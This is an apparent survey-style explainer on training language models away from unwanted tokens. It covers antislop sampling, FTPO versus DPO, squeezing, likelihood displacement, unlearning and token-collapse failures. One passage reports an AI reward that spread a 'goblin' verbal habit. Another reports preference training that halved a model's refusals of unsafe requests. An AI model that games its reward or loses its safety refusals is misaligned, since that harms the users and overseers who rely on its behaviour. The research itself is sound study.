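A moderate strength still lets the model use a banned word when the text needs it. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving and the model begins with "The art of", after which "Tapestry" has a probability of 0.99 and the runner-up, "Mural", has 0.0005. At s = 0.2, the sampler divides the probability of "Tapestry" by 100, giving 0.0099. "Mural" is now about 5% as likely as "Tapestry", so a min-p threshold of 10% removes "Mural" and leaves "Tapestry". At s = 0.4, the divisor is 10,000, and "Mural" is about five times as likely as "Tapestry".

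On Gemma, the sampler removed every listed pattern and raised the writing score above the baseline. It can also remove constructions that a word list can't capture, such as "It's not X, it's Y", which was 6.3 times as common in some models as in human writing. Paech and colleagues wrote search patterns with dozens of exceptions to detect this construction, and the sampler eliminated it from Qwen3-4B's output. They report this result for the sampler but not for a trained model.

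Returning to an earlier position slows generation because it discards finished text, and a long list can trigger hundreds of returns in one story. Tokens per second fell by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000, so the same story would take about 3 times as long with the shorter list and 25 times as long with the longer one. Paech and colleagues call these worst cases, since few users need such long lists and integrating the method more tightly with the generating software would make it faster.

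### Final Token Preference Optimization

Training moves the cost from every later story to a single stage beforehand. The sampler supplies the examples for it. Suppose that a model has written "Once upon a time, Princess" and continues with "Elara". The sampler goes back one token and finds other names that pass the min-p filter. The training example then consists of:

- the prompt and the story up to "Princess"
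- one rejected token, "Elara"
- several acceptable tokens, such as "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde"

Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), which Liquid AI later applied to repetition loops, trains the model only on the last token position in each example. It sets one unwanted token against several acceptable ones, whereas the contrastive token loss set many unwanted tokens against one correct token. In the published settings, each example needs at least four acceptable tokens.

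For a longer phrase, training rejects only the first token. Training against "voice barely above a whisper" therefore lowers the probability of "voice", even though the sentence could have continued harmlessly after that word. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem when they flagged whole phrases. The Antislop pipeline limits the damage by using fewer examples of the most frequent violations.

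The first part of the loss compares logits. Write Δ for an acceptable token's logit minus the rejected token's logit, and m for the margin by which the acceptable token should win. Each acceptable token contributes

log(1 + exp(m − Δ))

with a weight of (m − Δ)/m, limited to the range from 0 to 1. The loss is the weighted average of these contributions. A token that is behind the rejected one gets the full weight of 1. Once it leads, its weight shrinks, and at a lead of m the weight is zero and that token drops out of the loss. The default margin is 2, at which an acceptable token is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the rejected one.

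Suppose that training has brought three of the names to different points. With the weights held fixed, the pushes on the logits are:

| Token | Lead over "Elara" | Weight | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madelyne | −1 | 1 | +0.64 |
| Nadia | +1 | 0.5 | +0.24 |
| Freya | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Elara | – | – | −0.88 |

Most of the upward push goes to the name that is furthest behind. The loss divides by the sum of the weights, so shrinking weights mainly redirect the push to the weaker alternatives. The total push stays substantial until the last alternative reaches the margin, and then it stops.

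DPO can train on the same examples, but it raises the logit of only one alternative in each and has no such cut-off. With β = 0.1, its gradient on the logits of a single-token pair is still 90% of its initial size after the gap between them has widened by 2.

### Penalties on logit drift

Two further loss terms keep the model close to the original. The first applies to the rejected and acceptable tokens, whose logits have to move for the training to work. It penalizes only drift beyond half a unit in each logit, squaring the excess, and has a weight of 0.05. The second penalizes the squared drift of all the other tokens' logits, with no allowance, and has a weight of 0.4. Both terms are averages, and the second is taken over nearly the whole vocabulary, so it penalizes a general shift much more than a change in one unrelated word.

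Paech and colleagues apply these penalties to logits because a token's probability can change even when its logit does not. Suppose "Elara" has probability 0.80, four other names have 0.04 each, and the rest of the vocabulary shares 0.04. If training lowers the logit of "Elara" by 4 and changes no other logit, its probability falls to about 0.07 and every other token becomes 4.7 times as likely, including words that make no sense after "Princess". A KL penalty that compared these probabilities with the original ones would push the unrelated logits down to counter the increase. The penalty on logits has no effect on them because they have not changed.

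Zhang and colleagues had avoided the same conflict by rescaling the original probabilities before computing the divergence. A penalty on logits is simpler, but it also applies to changes that have no effect on the probabilities, such as adding the same amount to every logit.

### Results on three models

The list of 2,000 patterns for Gemma contained 1,000 words, 500 two-word sequences and 500 three-word sequences. Paech and colleagues trained small add-on weights for the output layer and the last five layers of the network. With both methods, they stopped training once 85% of the acceptable tokens outranked the rejected ones. The writing score is based on pieces written for 1,000 new prompts, and the long-story score on stories of about 30,000 tokens. Diversity is a combined measure of how varied the vocabulary is, scaled so that the original model scores 100.

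| Training | Patterns removed | Writing | Long stories | Diversity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma-3-12B | – | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | .590 | .888 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92.4% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101.1 | .559 | .876 |
| FTPO, 4,000 | 90.2% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 97.7 | .565 | .880 |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95.1 | .592 | .889 |
| DPO, 2,000 | 82.0% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91.0 | .541 | .847 |
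| DPO, 4,000 | 80.6% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 81.9 | .549 | .861 |
| DPO, 8,000 | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 73.9 | .571 | .864 |

FTPO removed more of the banned patterns than DPO and did far less damage to the writing. Its lead in suppression shrank from 10 percentage points with the shortest ban list to 2 with the longest, while its lead in writing quality grew.

According to the abstract, FTPO maintained or improved performance on tests in other fields. The results for the longest list match this, but with 2,000 patterns the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from .590 to .559, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by about one point. Under both methods, the MMLU score fell most with the shortest list, possibly because a similar number of examples was spread over fewer patterns, so training pushed harder against each one. This would also explain why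 suppression weakened as the list grew. Each setting has only one result, so chance differences between training runs could also explain some of these effects.

The table understates how well DPO can perform. In a separate test with 1,000 patterns, the DPO model's writing deteriorated once about 40% of the preferred tokens outranked the rejected ones, and the 85% target took it well past that point. The main comparison also used β = 0.1. Raising β to 1 makes the comparison fairer, and FTPO still does clearly better. DPO's loss of quality stayed below 1% at that setting, but it removed only 74.7% of the patterns, compared with 94.4% for FTPO on the same data.

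The other two models each had a list of 1,000 patterns and no DPO run for comparison:

| Model | Patterns removed | Writing, before / after | Long stories, before / after | MMLU, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 89.5% | 72.9 / 74.6 | 56.0 / 58.4 | .812 / .811 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4% | 64.3 / 63.2 | 36.8 / 35.6 | .801 / .799 |

Llama began to repeat itself and produce other faults under preference training, so Paech and colleagues trained only its output layer. This protected its writing but left a third of the patterns in place. Llama, the largest of the three models, was therefore the hardest to change safely, but with only one model of that size, we can't tell whether size was the reason.

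Only AI models judged quality. GPT-5 scored the shorter pieces for grammar, formatting, coherence, consistency, repetition and overall quality, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored the long stories. Paech and colleagues list a replication with human raters as future work. Most of the criteria for the shorter pieces would detect damage to the text, but none measures clichés or originality. A score near the baseline is therefore good evidence that the training did little damage, but it doesn't show that readers would enjoy the stories more.

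The suppression figures also cover only the patterns on the list. A model that can no longer write "Elara" may settle on another name. The pipeline can recount after the first round of bans and add new patterns, but the published settings for the 2,000-pattern list add none. Diversity stayed between 95 and 102 across the three models, so removing the clichés did not make the vocabulary noticeably more varied by this measure. However, when Paech and colleagues grouped models and human authors by their most overused words and phrases, the retrained Gemma came closer to the human authors than any other model they tested. This suggests the replacements were at least less typical of AI models than the patterns they replaced.

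### Training without the safeguards

To see what the margin and the penalties contribute, Paech and colleagues changed one setting at a time and trained Gemma towards a stricter target of 95%. The last three columns show how far the logits moved on average:

| Setting | Writing | Patterns removed | Acceptable tokens | Rejected token | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 67.9 | 84.5% | +1.23 | −3.93 | −0.26 |
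| Margin of 16 instead of 2 | 19.6 | 98.2% | +1.48 | −7.02 | −0.35 |
| No penalty on acceptable and rejected tokens | 39.7 | 94.5% | −2.91 | −8.31 | −3.17 |
| Penalty eight times as strong | 69.7 | 55.9% | +1.18 | −1.50 | +0.07 |

A margin of 16 requires an acceptable token to be almost nine million times as likely as the rejected one, so in practice the loss never switches off. The trained model produced almost none of the patterns, but its output broke down into repeating single words.

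Without the penalty on the acceptable and rejected tokens, the acceptable tokens and the rest of the vocabulary all fell by about 3, and a shared fall doesn't change probabilities. Relative to the rest of the vocabulary, the acceptable tokens gained only 0.26 and the rejected token lost 5.1, compared with a gain of 1.5 and a loss of 3.7 under the default settings. The penalty therefore seems to make training raise the alternatives as well as lower the cliché. Paech and colleagues write that quality fell by 71% without the penalty, but their figures show a fall of 42%. The 71% fall occurred with a margin of 16.

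The strong penalty gave the best writing score of all, but nearly half of the patterns survived.

### Banned phrases on request

A user may want a banned word in a story, such as the name Elara. Paech and colleagues tested whether their methods allow this by asking for a 500-word story that used a banned phrase exactly three times. They report that the methods let banned phrases through when the prompt required them. At s = 0.4, the sampler removed 90% of the banned patterns from ordinary stories but fully permitted them on request. The request presumably makes every alternative much less likely than "Mural" was in the essay example.

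The size of the logit changes suggests how a trained model could behave in the same way. Under the default settings in the table above, the gap between the rejected and acceptable tokens shifted by about 5.2 logits, which changes their relative odds by a factor of about 170. In an ordinary opening, "Elara" may be ten times as likely as "Nadia", so the shift would make "Nadia" the more likely name. If a request makes "Elara" 10,000 times as likely as "Nadia", the same shift leaves it nearly 60 times as likely. A token ban, by contrast, removes the token however strongly the context favors it.

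### A verbal habit traced to its reward

FTPO corrects a finished model's habits without identifying their cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an attempt to find the cause of one such habit. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. The increase seemed harmless until GPT-5.4 brought a larger one.

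Most of the goblin mentions were in responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. This setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as everywhere else. OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

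The reward applied only under the Nerdy setting, but during training the words also became more common without that setting, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which some of the model's rewarded answers became examples for later likelihood training, which made the habit more general. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found mentions of frogs, but most of these were legitimate.

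OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered out training examples that contained the creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had the Nerdy setting. OpenAI relied on an instruction to suppress these mentions in its coding tool, Codex. The company gives no figure for how well the filtering or the instruction worked.

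A penalty on "goblin" would have worked against a reward that kept reinforcing the word. It would also have needed an entry for each new creature, while removing the reward deals with all of them at once. Only a developer who controls the original training and can find the cause can remove the reward. People who download a finished model such as Gemma can't search its rewards or training data, so they have to correct the output.

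## When pushing text down makes a model repeat itself

When the margin was too wide, FTPO reduced Gemma's stories to single words repeated over and over, although no training example encouraged repetition. Welleck and colleagues had used a penalty to stop such loops, but penalties can also cause them. One cause is how negative likelihood treats tokens that are already rare.

### The squeezing effect

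Suppose a model gives its favourite token a probability of 0.9, two acceptable alternatives 0.09 and 0.009, and an unwanted token 0.001. The penalties alone push the logits as follows:

| Token | Probability | Negative likelihood | Unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 0.900 | +0.9 | +0.0009 |
| Alternative | 0.090 | +0.09 | +0.00009 |
| Weaker alternative | 0.009 | +0.009 | +0.000009 |
| Unwanted | 0.001 | −0.999 | −0.001 |

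When the update is applied directly to the logits with a learning rate of 0.1, negative likelihood raises the most likely token's probability from 0.900 to 0.907. It lowers the acceptable alternatives from 0.090 to 0.084 and from 0.0090 to 0.0083. About 98% of the most likely token's gain comes from these alternatives, because the unwanted token's probability was already close to zero. Unlikelihood raises the most likely token's probability by less than 0.00001.

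The alternatives lose probability even though their logits rise, because the favourite's logit rises more. For a small step of negative likelihood, a token j other than the unwanted one gains probability only if

p_j > Σ_k p_k² − p_u

where p_u is the probability of the unwanted token. Here the threshold is 0.817, which only the favourite exceeds. In the earlier four-token example, where the unwanted token had a probability of 0.60, the threshold is negative and every other token gains. The harm therefore arises when one token dominates and the unwanted token is already rare. Unlikelihood has the same threshold because it pushes the logits in the same proportions, but the factor p/(1 − p) makes its update about a thousand times smaller in this case.

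Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* and used it to explain why running DPO for too long makes even the preferred replies less likely. The replies they studied were not generated by the model being trained, so they may have had a low probability from the start. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* adds that the rarer the unwanted token is, the more probability the most likely token gains and the other tokens lose. Squeezing can lead to loops when the most likely token continues a phrase already in the text, because repeated text becomes more probable with each repetition, as Xu and colleagues found.

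Mouiche and Bahi measured the effect in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model during DPO. Log-probability fell by 26.35 for the rejected replies and by 11.90 for the preferred replies, but rose by 5.85 for the model's own most probable outputs. The training succeeded by DPO's measure, the gap between preferred and rejected replies, which widened by 14.45.

Reinforcement learning may have the same problem when it lowers the probability of wrong answers. In *SPS*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a mathematics model this way and tested whether it could solve a problem in at least one of 128 attempts. Its success rate did not rise steadily with more training, which they attribute to squeezing. But rewarding correct answers also narrows a model's output, so this result does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

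### Preferred replies that become less likely

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, give the name likelihood displacement to a fall in the average log-probability of preferred replies while the preference loss improves. Earlier explanations had blamed long replies or interference between many examples. To exclude both, they trained each model by DPO on a single prompt with one-token replies. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

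| Model | Training pair | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" |

The largest fall in probability was harmless because the probability went to other forms of "yes". In the other three cases, some probability also went to words with a different or opposite meaning.

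A DPO step can change the logits of tokens outside the preferred and rejected pair, even though its gradient would be zero for those tokens if the logits were independent. This is because a network computes every logit from the same hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the text so far, by multiplying it with an output vector for each token. The DPO step moves this hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

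Suppose the preferred reply, "No", has the vector (1, 0), "Never" has (1, 1) and "Yes" has (−1, −1). Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (0, −1). Moving the hidden state one unit in that direction changes the logit of "No" by 0, "Never" by −1 and "Yes" by +1. "No" gains on "Never" as intended, but "Yes" gains on both. The subtraction removes more of the preferred reply's own direction when the two replies have more in common.

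For longer replies, Razin and colleagues measure this similarity with the CHES score:

CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − H⁺·H⁺

where H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the hidden states over the preferred and rejected replies. High scores identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement. The consequences can be serious. When they used preference training to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this, and did so more effectively than adding a likelihood term.

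### Unlearning memorised passages

A developer who wants a model to forget a memorised passage often has no preferred reply to train it on. The simplest method is gradient ascent on the passage's loss, which lowers the probability the model assigns to the passage. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) reports that this made larger models forget target passages with little or no loss of general ability. Forgetting the passages in sequence worked better than forgetting them all at once.

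Longer or heavier training is riskier because the loss has no lower limit. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), or NPO, addresses this by keeping only the rejected half of DPO. The loss is

(2/β) · log(1 + (π/π₀)^β)

where π is the passage's current probability and π₀ its original one. The gradient is that of negative likelihood multiplied by 2r/(1 + r), where r = (π/π₀)^β. This factor is 1 at the start. With β = 0.1, it drops to 0.24 once the passage's log-probability has fallen by 20, and to about 0.01 after a fall of 50. Training therefore slows down but never quite stops.

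Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, found that the slowdown was not enough for code. They had CodeLlama-7B memorise 100 code files and then trained it to forget them. Gradient ascent, NPO and two other methods scored about 90% on forgetting, measured by how little the output overlapped with the original files. But the model's success on ordinary programming problems fell by more than 60%. Some outputs collapsed into frequent tokens such as line breaks, and others broke the programming language's rules.

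Their own method, PROD, trains the model towards a fixed target. Like the targeted update of Zhang and colleagues, it deletes the unwanted token and rescales the others, but it first keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach 80% of the probability. In the four-token example, the two most likely alternatives get 0.714 and 0.286, and the last token gets zero. Jiang and colleagues compute the target from the original model throughout training. When they recomputed it from the model being trained, the output tended to collapse onto the most frequent token.

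They compared methods by the share of competing results that each one beat on forgetting or general ability without doing worse on the other:

| Method | Copyrighted files | Insecure code | Outdated functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.153 | 0.133 | 0.315 |
| NPO | 0.006 | 0.245 | 0.516 |
| PROD | 0.418 | 0.704 | 0.580 |

NPO did better than gradient ascent on the two tasks with shorter passages but worse on whole files. PROD was best on all three. The comparison may exaggerate PROD's lead, because Jiang and colleagues chose each method's learning rate for the best forgetting. For a loss without a fixed target, this favours the most destructive settings. PROD's cutoff can also make the output less varied. If the most likely token already has a probability of 0.9, the target raises that to 1.

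*PROD* is one of several successors to gradient ascent. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) mixes generated normal data into the training on unwanted text, much as He and Glass alternated negative and positive updates.

Even a fluent model may not have forgotten the content. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) sampled replies from a model and grouped them by probability. The most probable replies were the closest in meaning to the text that training was meant to remove. Gradient ascent and NPO both made these rewordings more likely at first. Their probability later collapsed too under gradient ascent, but stayed raised under NPO. A test that checks only for the original wording would therefore overstate NPO's success.

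### A collapse that ranking scores missed

Squeezing strengthens a token that the model already favours. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, describe a collapse onto tokens that the original model almost never used. They trained Llama-2-7B on 5,383 lists of driving decisions, each containing four responses ranked by how severe their physical consequences would be. The score s of a response was its average log-probability per token. The loss first compares the best response with the whole list, then the second-best with those below it, and so on. Stage k contributes

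−log[ exp(β·s_k) / Σ_(j≥k) exp(β·s_j) ]

The training succeeded on the measure that the loss optimises, with the model giving the best response the highest score on 99.5% of 600 new lists. But when the model generated text, nearly every sample degenerated into the token "textt", a fragment that the original model had ranked extremely low. Li and colleagues compared the model's probabilities on rejected responses before and after training, and found that 89% of the probability removed from other tokens had gone to "textt".

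They repeated the training on 17 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and 14 collapsed within six times the original number of steps. Twelve of these collapsed onto a single token, while Qwen2.5-14B mostly cycled through forms of the word "collision" and Gemma-2-9B through forms of "crash". Llama-3.2-3B stayed nearly as fluent as before even after the longest training. The other two survivors, Phi-3-mini and Gemma-2-2B, had only half as much training. Llama-2-7B also collapsed onto "textt" when all its weights were trainable, so the collapse was not a side effect of training small add-on weights.

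### A shared shift in the hidden states

The cause was that training moved the model's final hidden state in nearly the same direction at every position, for every prompt, and for both preferred and rejected responses. Li and colleagues call this the common-mode offset. It barely affected the ranking loss, which depends only on differences between scores and so hardly changes when all the scores fall together.

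In four runs that collapsed, adding the offset alone to the original model lowered the natural log-probability of both preferred and rejected responses by 15 to 65 nats per token. Each one-nat drop divides a probability by about 2.7. The gap between the responses changed by an average of only 0.2 to 2.7 nats.

Because each logit is the product of the hidden state and a token's output vector, the offset also raises or lowers each token's logit by the same amount at every position. The largest increase goes to a token whose vector is long and points in the direction of the offset. On the driving data, most of the winning tokens had unusually long vectors and did not occur in Wikitext-103. But a model can also collapse onto an ordinary token, as Llama-2-7B did with "Conf" when trained with the same loss on UltraFeedback, a collection of general preference pairs.

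The bonus has little visible effect until it exceeds the original model's preference for its top token. Suppose the top token leads "textt" by 20 logits. With a bonus of 10, "textt" is still about 22,000 times less likely than the top token, but with a bonus of 25 it is about 150 times more likely. Li and colleagues call the bonus divided by the original lead the dose. Among 510 checkpoints from runs that eventually collapsed, none with a median dose below one ranked the winning token first at more than half of positions. The takeover typically took only 100 to 300 steps.

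Four interventions support the claim that the offset caused the collapse:

- Adding only the offset to the original hidden states put the collapse token first at nearly every position in the rejected responses, while adding only the rest of the change rarely did.
- Hiding the offset from the rejected side of the loss during training prevented the collapse in Llama-2-7B.
- Adding the offset to an untrained copy of the base model made it collapse on every new prompt, while random shifts of the same size did not.
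- Subtracting half of the offset's effect on the logits while the collapsed model generated text reduced its degenerate outputs from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts.

Banning the repeated token would not have been enough. When Li and colleagues removed only the offset's bonus for "textt", 22% of the outputs were still degenerate because the model repeated a rare Cyrillic token instead. Removing the whole offset restored ordinary text, but the model still didn't produce the answer format used in the training data because it had never learned it.

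Squeezing raises the token the model already ranks highest, but this failure raises tokens that were very unlikely. The collapse tokens typically began 17 to 39 nats below the original model's top choice, making them at least 24 million times less likely. A shared change in hidden states raised them, whereas squeezing requires only the softmax and pushing down hard on a rare token.

### Why standard DPO did not collapse

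Li and colleagues compared several losses on Llama-2-7B using the same UltraFeedback pairs. SimPO is a variant of DPO that uses the average log-probability per token and has no frozen reference model. A loss's demand is roughly the gap per token at which it stops pushing. The last column is the share of prompts on which an automatic judge preferred the trained model's output to the base model's:

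| Training | Demand, nats per token | Dose | Degenerate samples | Preferred to base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 42 | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
| Per-token ranking with a reference model | 42 | 1.91 | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO | 2.4 | 0.29 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, all weights, three times as long | 2.4 | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
| DPO | 0.3 | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, three times as long | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

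Li and colleagues attribute DPO's resistance to the collapse to the smaller gap per token that its loss requires. Its reference model was not the reason, because adding one to the per-token loss did not prevent the collapse. A logistic loss has almost no gradient once the gap multiplied by β reaches 5. With β = 0.12 and scores averaged per token, the gap must reach 5/0.12, or about 42 nats per token. DPO sums the score over the whole response, so with β = 0.1 and their average response of 182 tokens, a gap of 5/(0.1 × 182), or about 0.3 nats per token, is enough.

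Low demand explains much of the difference but not all. SimPO passed a dose of one after long training despite its modest demand, while DPO stayed below one even with β as low as 0.0003, where its demand is about 92 nats per token. The way a loss combines the tokens of a response therefore seems to matter independently of demand.

SimPO's ordinary run also shows that a model can deteriorate without repeating itself. Its outputs often turned into strings of unrelated words, which standard repetition measures don't detect, and the judge preferred the base model's output on about nine prompts in ten. SimPO did better when it started from a model that already had supervised fine-tuning, winning 63% of comparisons against that model, but training three times as long lowered this to 34%.

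Across 17 Llama-2 runs, models that ranked new responses more accurately tended to write responses that the judge preferred less often (rank correlation of −0.78). A developer therefore cannot use ranking accuracy to check whether a model still writes well. Nearly all of these experiments used base models, and most settings had only one training run, so they do not show how often the collapse would occur in commercial training.

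Adding a likelihood term on the preferred response did not remove the underlying fault. After three times the usual training, only 2% of Llama-2-7B's samples were degenerate, but 71% of the released probability still went to one rare token, which tended to dominate the output after the answer ended. Hiding the offset from the loss and also penalising its size or its effect on the vocabulary prevented the collapse in four models over the training lengths tested. Where direct comparisons were available, ranking accuracy stayed within about two points of the untreated runs. With six times the usual training, some of the released probability went to other tokens, including punctuation and early end markers.

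### Gating the push on rare replies

Several repairs for squeezing reduce the negative update when the rejected reply is already unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces the problem in models that handle images and text to such "easy negatives", which still produce large gradients after they have little left to teach. Mouiche and Bahi's Gate-DPO multiplies the rejected reply's term in the DPO loss by

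g = 1 / (1 + exp(−50(s − 0.1)))

where s is the geometric mean of the reply's token probabilities. At s = 0.3, the gate is almost fully open. At 0.1 it halves the term, and at 0.02 it leaves about 2%. Because the loss then registers a smaller gap, it also continues to raise the preferred reply for longer.

These are the changes in log-probability on the Pythia model. IPO and Cal-DPO are DPO variants that discourage the gap from growing without limit.

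| Training | Gap | Preferred replies | Unrelated replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

The gate reversed the fall in preferred replies and removed most of the collateral change. Cal-DPO did nearly as well without a gate, so limiting the gap may account for much of the benefit. Mouiche and Bahi also report less squeezing in three other models, including two with seven billion parameters. The gate's threshold worked better for some models than for others.

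A gate limits the downward push but doesn't control which tokens gain the lost probability. In *Anchored Policy Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) add an upward push during reinforcement learning. When an answer is wrong, the method raises the total probability of the original model's eight most likely tokens at each position, excluding the token used in the wrong answer. They chose eight because, in a test on 1,000 mathematics problems, the original model's top token matched the written solution at 84% of positions, and one of its top eight matched at 97%. The method improved single-attempt accuracy by up to 6% over training with a KL penalty and recovered some of the variety that ordinary reinforcement learning loses. It can still strengthen a bad alternative that is among the eight.

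### Does unlikelihood explode on confident tokens?

*Negative Self-Distillation* (Pei, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the push where the model is very confident. The model solves a mathematics problem, and two frozen copies then score each token of the solution. One copy receives only the problem, and the other also receives an instruction to reason carelessly. The gate, G, is the amount by which this instruction raises a token's probability, or zero if the probability falls. Training penalises tokens with a positive G.

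Ordinary unlikelihood puts a bounded push on a token's logit, even when the token's probability is near 1. Pei and colleagues argue that it would cause a "gradient explosion" on such tokens, and Mu and colleagues make a similar claim, but Pei and colleagues' own appendix derives the push as G·p, which cannot exceed 1. A program that uses a low-precision number format can still fail numerically, because it may round 0.999 up to 1 and then try to take the logarithm of zero.

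Bounded updates can still damage the model when they apply to the wrong tokens. Suppose the model correctly ends a sentence with a full stop at a probability of 0.99. With G = 1, unlikelihood pushes that logit down by 0.99, while a likelihood update would raise it by only 0.01. A long solution contains many such tokens, and their updates add up in the shared weights, so the model could lose its ability to punctuate even if no single gradient is large.

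The gate reduces this risk. If the careless instruction raises the full stop's probability only from 0.990 to 0.995, G is 0.005 and the push is also about 0.005. But on average, the gate still gave style tokens 2.6 to 3.5 times as much weight as tokens that carried the mathematics, compared with 5.4 times for another self-training method. Replacing the careless instruction with an irrelevant Wikipedia passage worked nearly as well, so the gate may not depend on identifying flawed reasoning.

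As a second safeguard, Pei and colleagues replace the unlikelihood loss with G/(2 − p), which changes the downward push to G·p(1 − p)/(2 − p)². With G = 1, the pushes are:

| Token's probability | Unlikelihood | Bounded loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.122 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.074 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.010 |

The new loss protects correct punctuation, but it also protects mistakes the model makes with high confidence. It would work poorly on a loop in which each repeated token has a probability of 0.99, because it would push those tokens down only about a hundredth as hard as ordinary unlikelihood does.

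The complete method raised Qwen3-4B's average score on seven mathematics tests by 7.5 percentage points and Qwen3-8B's by 6.0. It also includes a KL term that keeps the model's probabilities close to their original values. When Pei and colleagues removed this term but kept the gate and the bounded loss, Qwen3-4B drifted far from the original model and training collapsed after about 120 steps.
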